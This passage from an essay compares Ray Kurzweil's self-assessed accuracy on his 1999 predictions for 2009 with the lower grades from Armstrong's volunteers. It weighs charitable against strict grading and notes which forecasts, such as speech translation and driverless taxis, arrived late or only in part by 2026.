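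Kurzweil gave himself 86 percent, about twice the score he got from Armstrong's nine volunteers. Lateness explains little of the gap, because counting all 12 late items, which he called "essentially correct", as failures still leaves him with 78 percent. Armstrong's list was also 25 items longer than Kurzweil's. If all 25 were failures too, Kurzweil would still have 115 correct out of 172, or 67 percent. The volunteers' figure rises only to 48 percent if we ignore the answers they left undecided. This comparison is approximate because the two lists don't match item for item, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from items Kurzweil called simply "correct". The two sides read the wording of those items differently, or disagreed about how much evidence was enough.

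### Charity and strictness

Graders have good reason to read Kurzweil charitably. Hindsight can make a bold prediction look trivial, and graders may mark a prediction false because they have never heard of the product that fulfils it. The reader who gave Kurzweil 10 to 20 percent was about to mark one item false until a link in Armstrong's post showed him that the systems existed. If a reader that careful could miss them, volunteers working through long lists probably missed others.

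Both problems are testable. One commenter proposed showing graders Kurzweil's arguments and counting how many grades changed. Another remembered reading the book in high school when it came out and marking in the margins which predictions he agreed with. A few dozen copies marked that way would be better evidence of what seemed obvious in 1999 than anyone's memory.

The case for strict grading is that a dated forecast should be judged on its timing. Many people in 1999 could have said that computers would one day understand speech, so a forecast for 2009 had to add when they would. One of Armstrong's readers objected even to the two-year allowance, arguing that when everyone thinks a development is inevitable, only good timing is impressive. Armstrong was equally firm about wording and held that if Kurzweil meant something other than what he wrote, Kurzweil was at fault for not spelling it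 out.

A lenient grader also needs a limit on how late a prediction can come true and still count as correct. A commenter who wanted more leniency for Kurzweil asked what that limit should be and how anyone could set it objectively. Perhaps nobody can, but a grader can choose a limit before looking at the results and apply it to every prediction, as Armstrong did. That seems fairer than deciding case by case, when the grader already knows which predictions would need extra time to count as correct.

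### The late predictions in 2026

Several of these technologies have since arrived. A commenter wrote in 2020 that speech recognition had really only come true within the last few years, as had translation apps good enough for ordinary conversation. If so, the translating telephone was most of a decade late, well beyond the year or two allowed for an "essentially correct" prediction. By 2026 ordinary phones take dictation and translate speech aloud, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities.

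This counts in Kurzweil's favour as a judge of what was possible, and anyone who dismissed these ideas as fantasy was wrong. But it does not make his forecasts for 2009 correct. Most feasible inventions turn up eventually, so a success means less the longer a grader is willing to wait. Some predictions also came true only in part. Every phone has dictation, but Kurzweil said that dictation would produce most text. He also said that self-driving cars would be guided by sensors in the highway, whereas the driverless taxis carry their own, so a highway department that trusted the forecast in 1999 would have spent its money on the wrong equipment.
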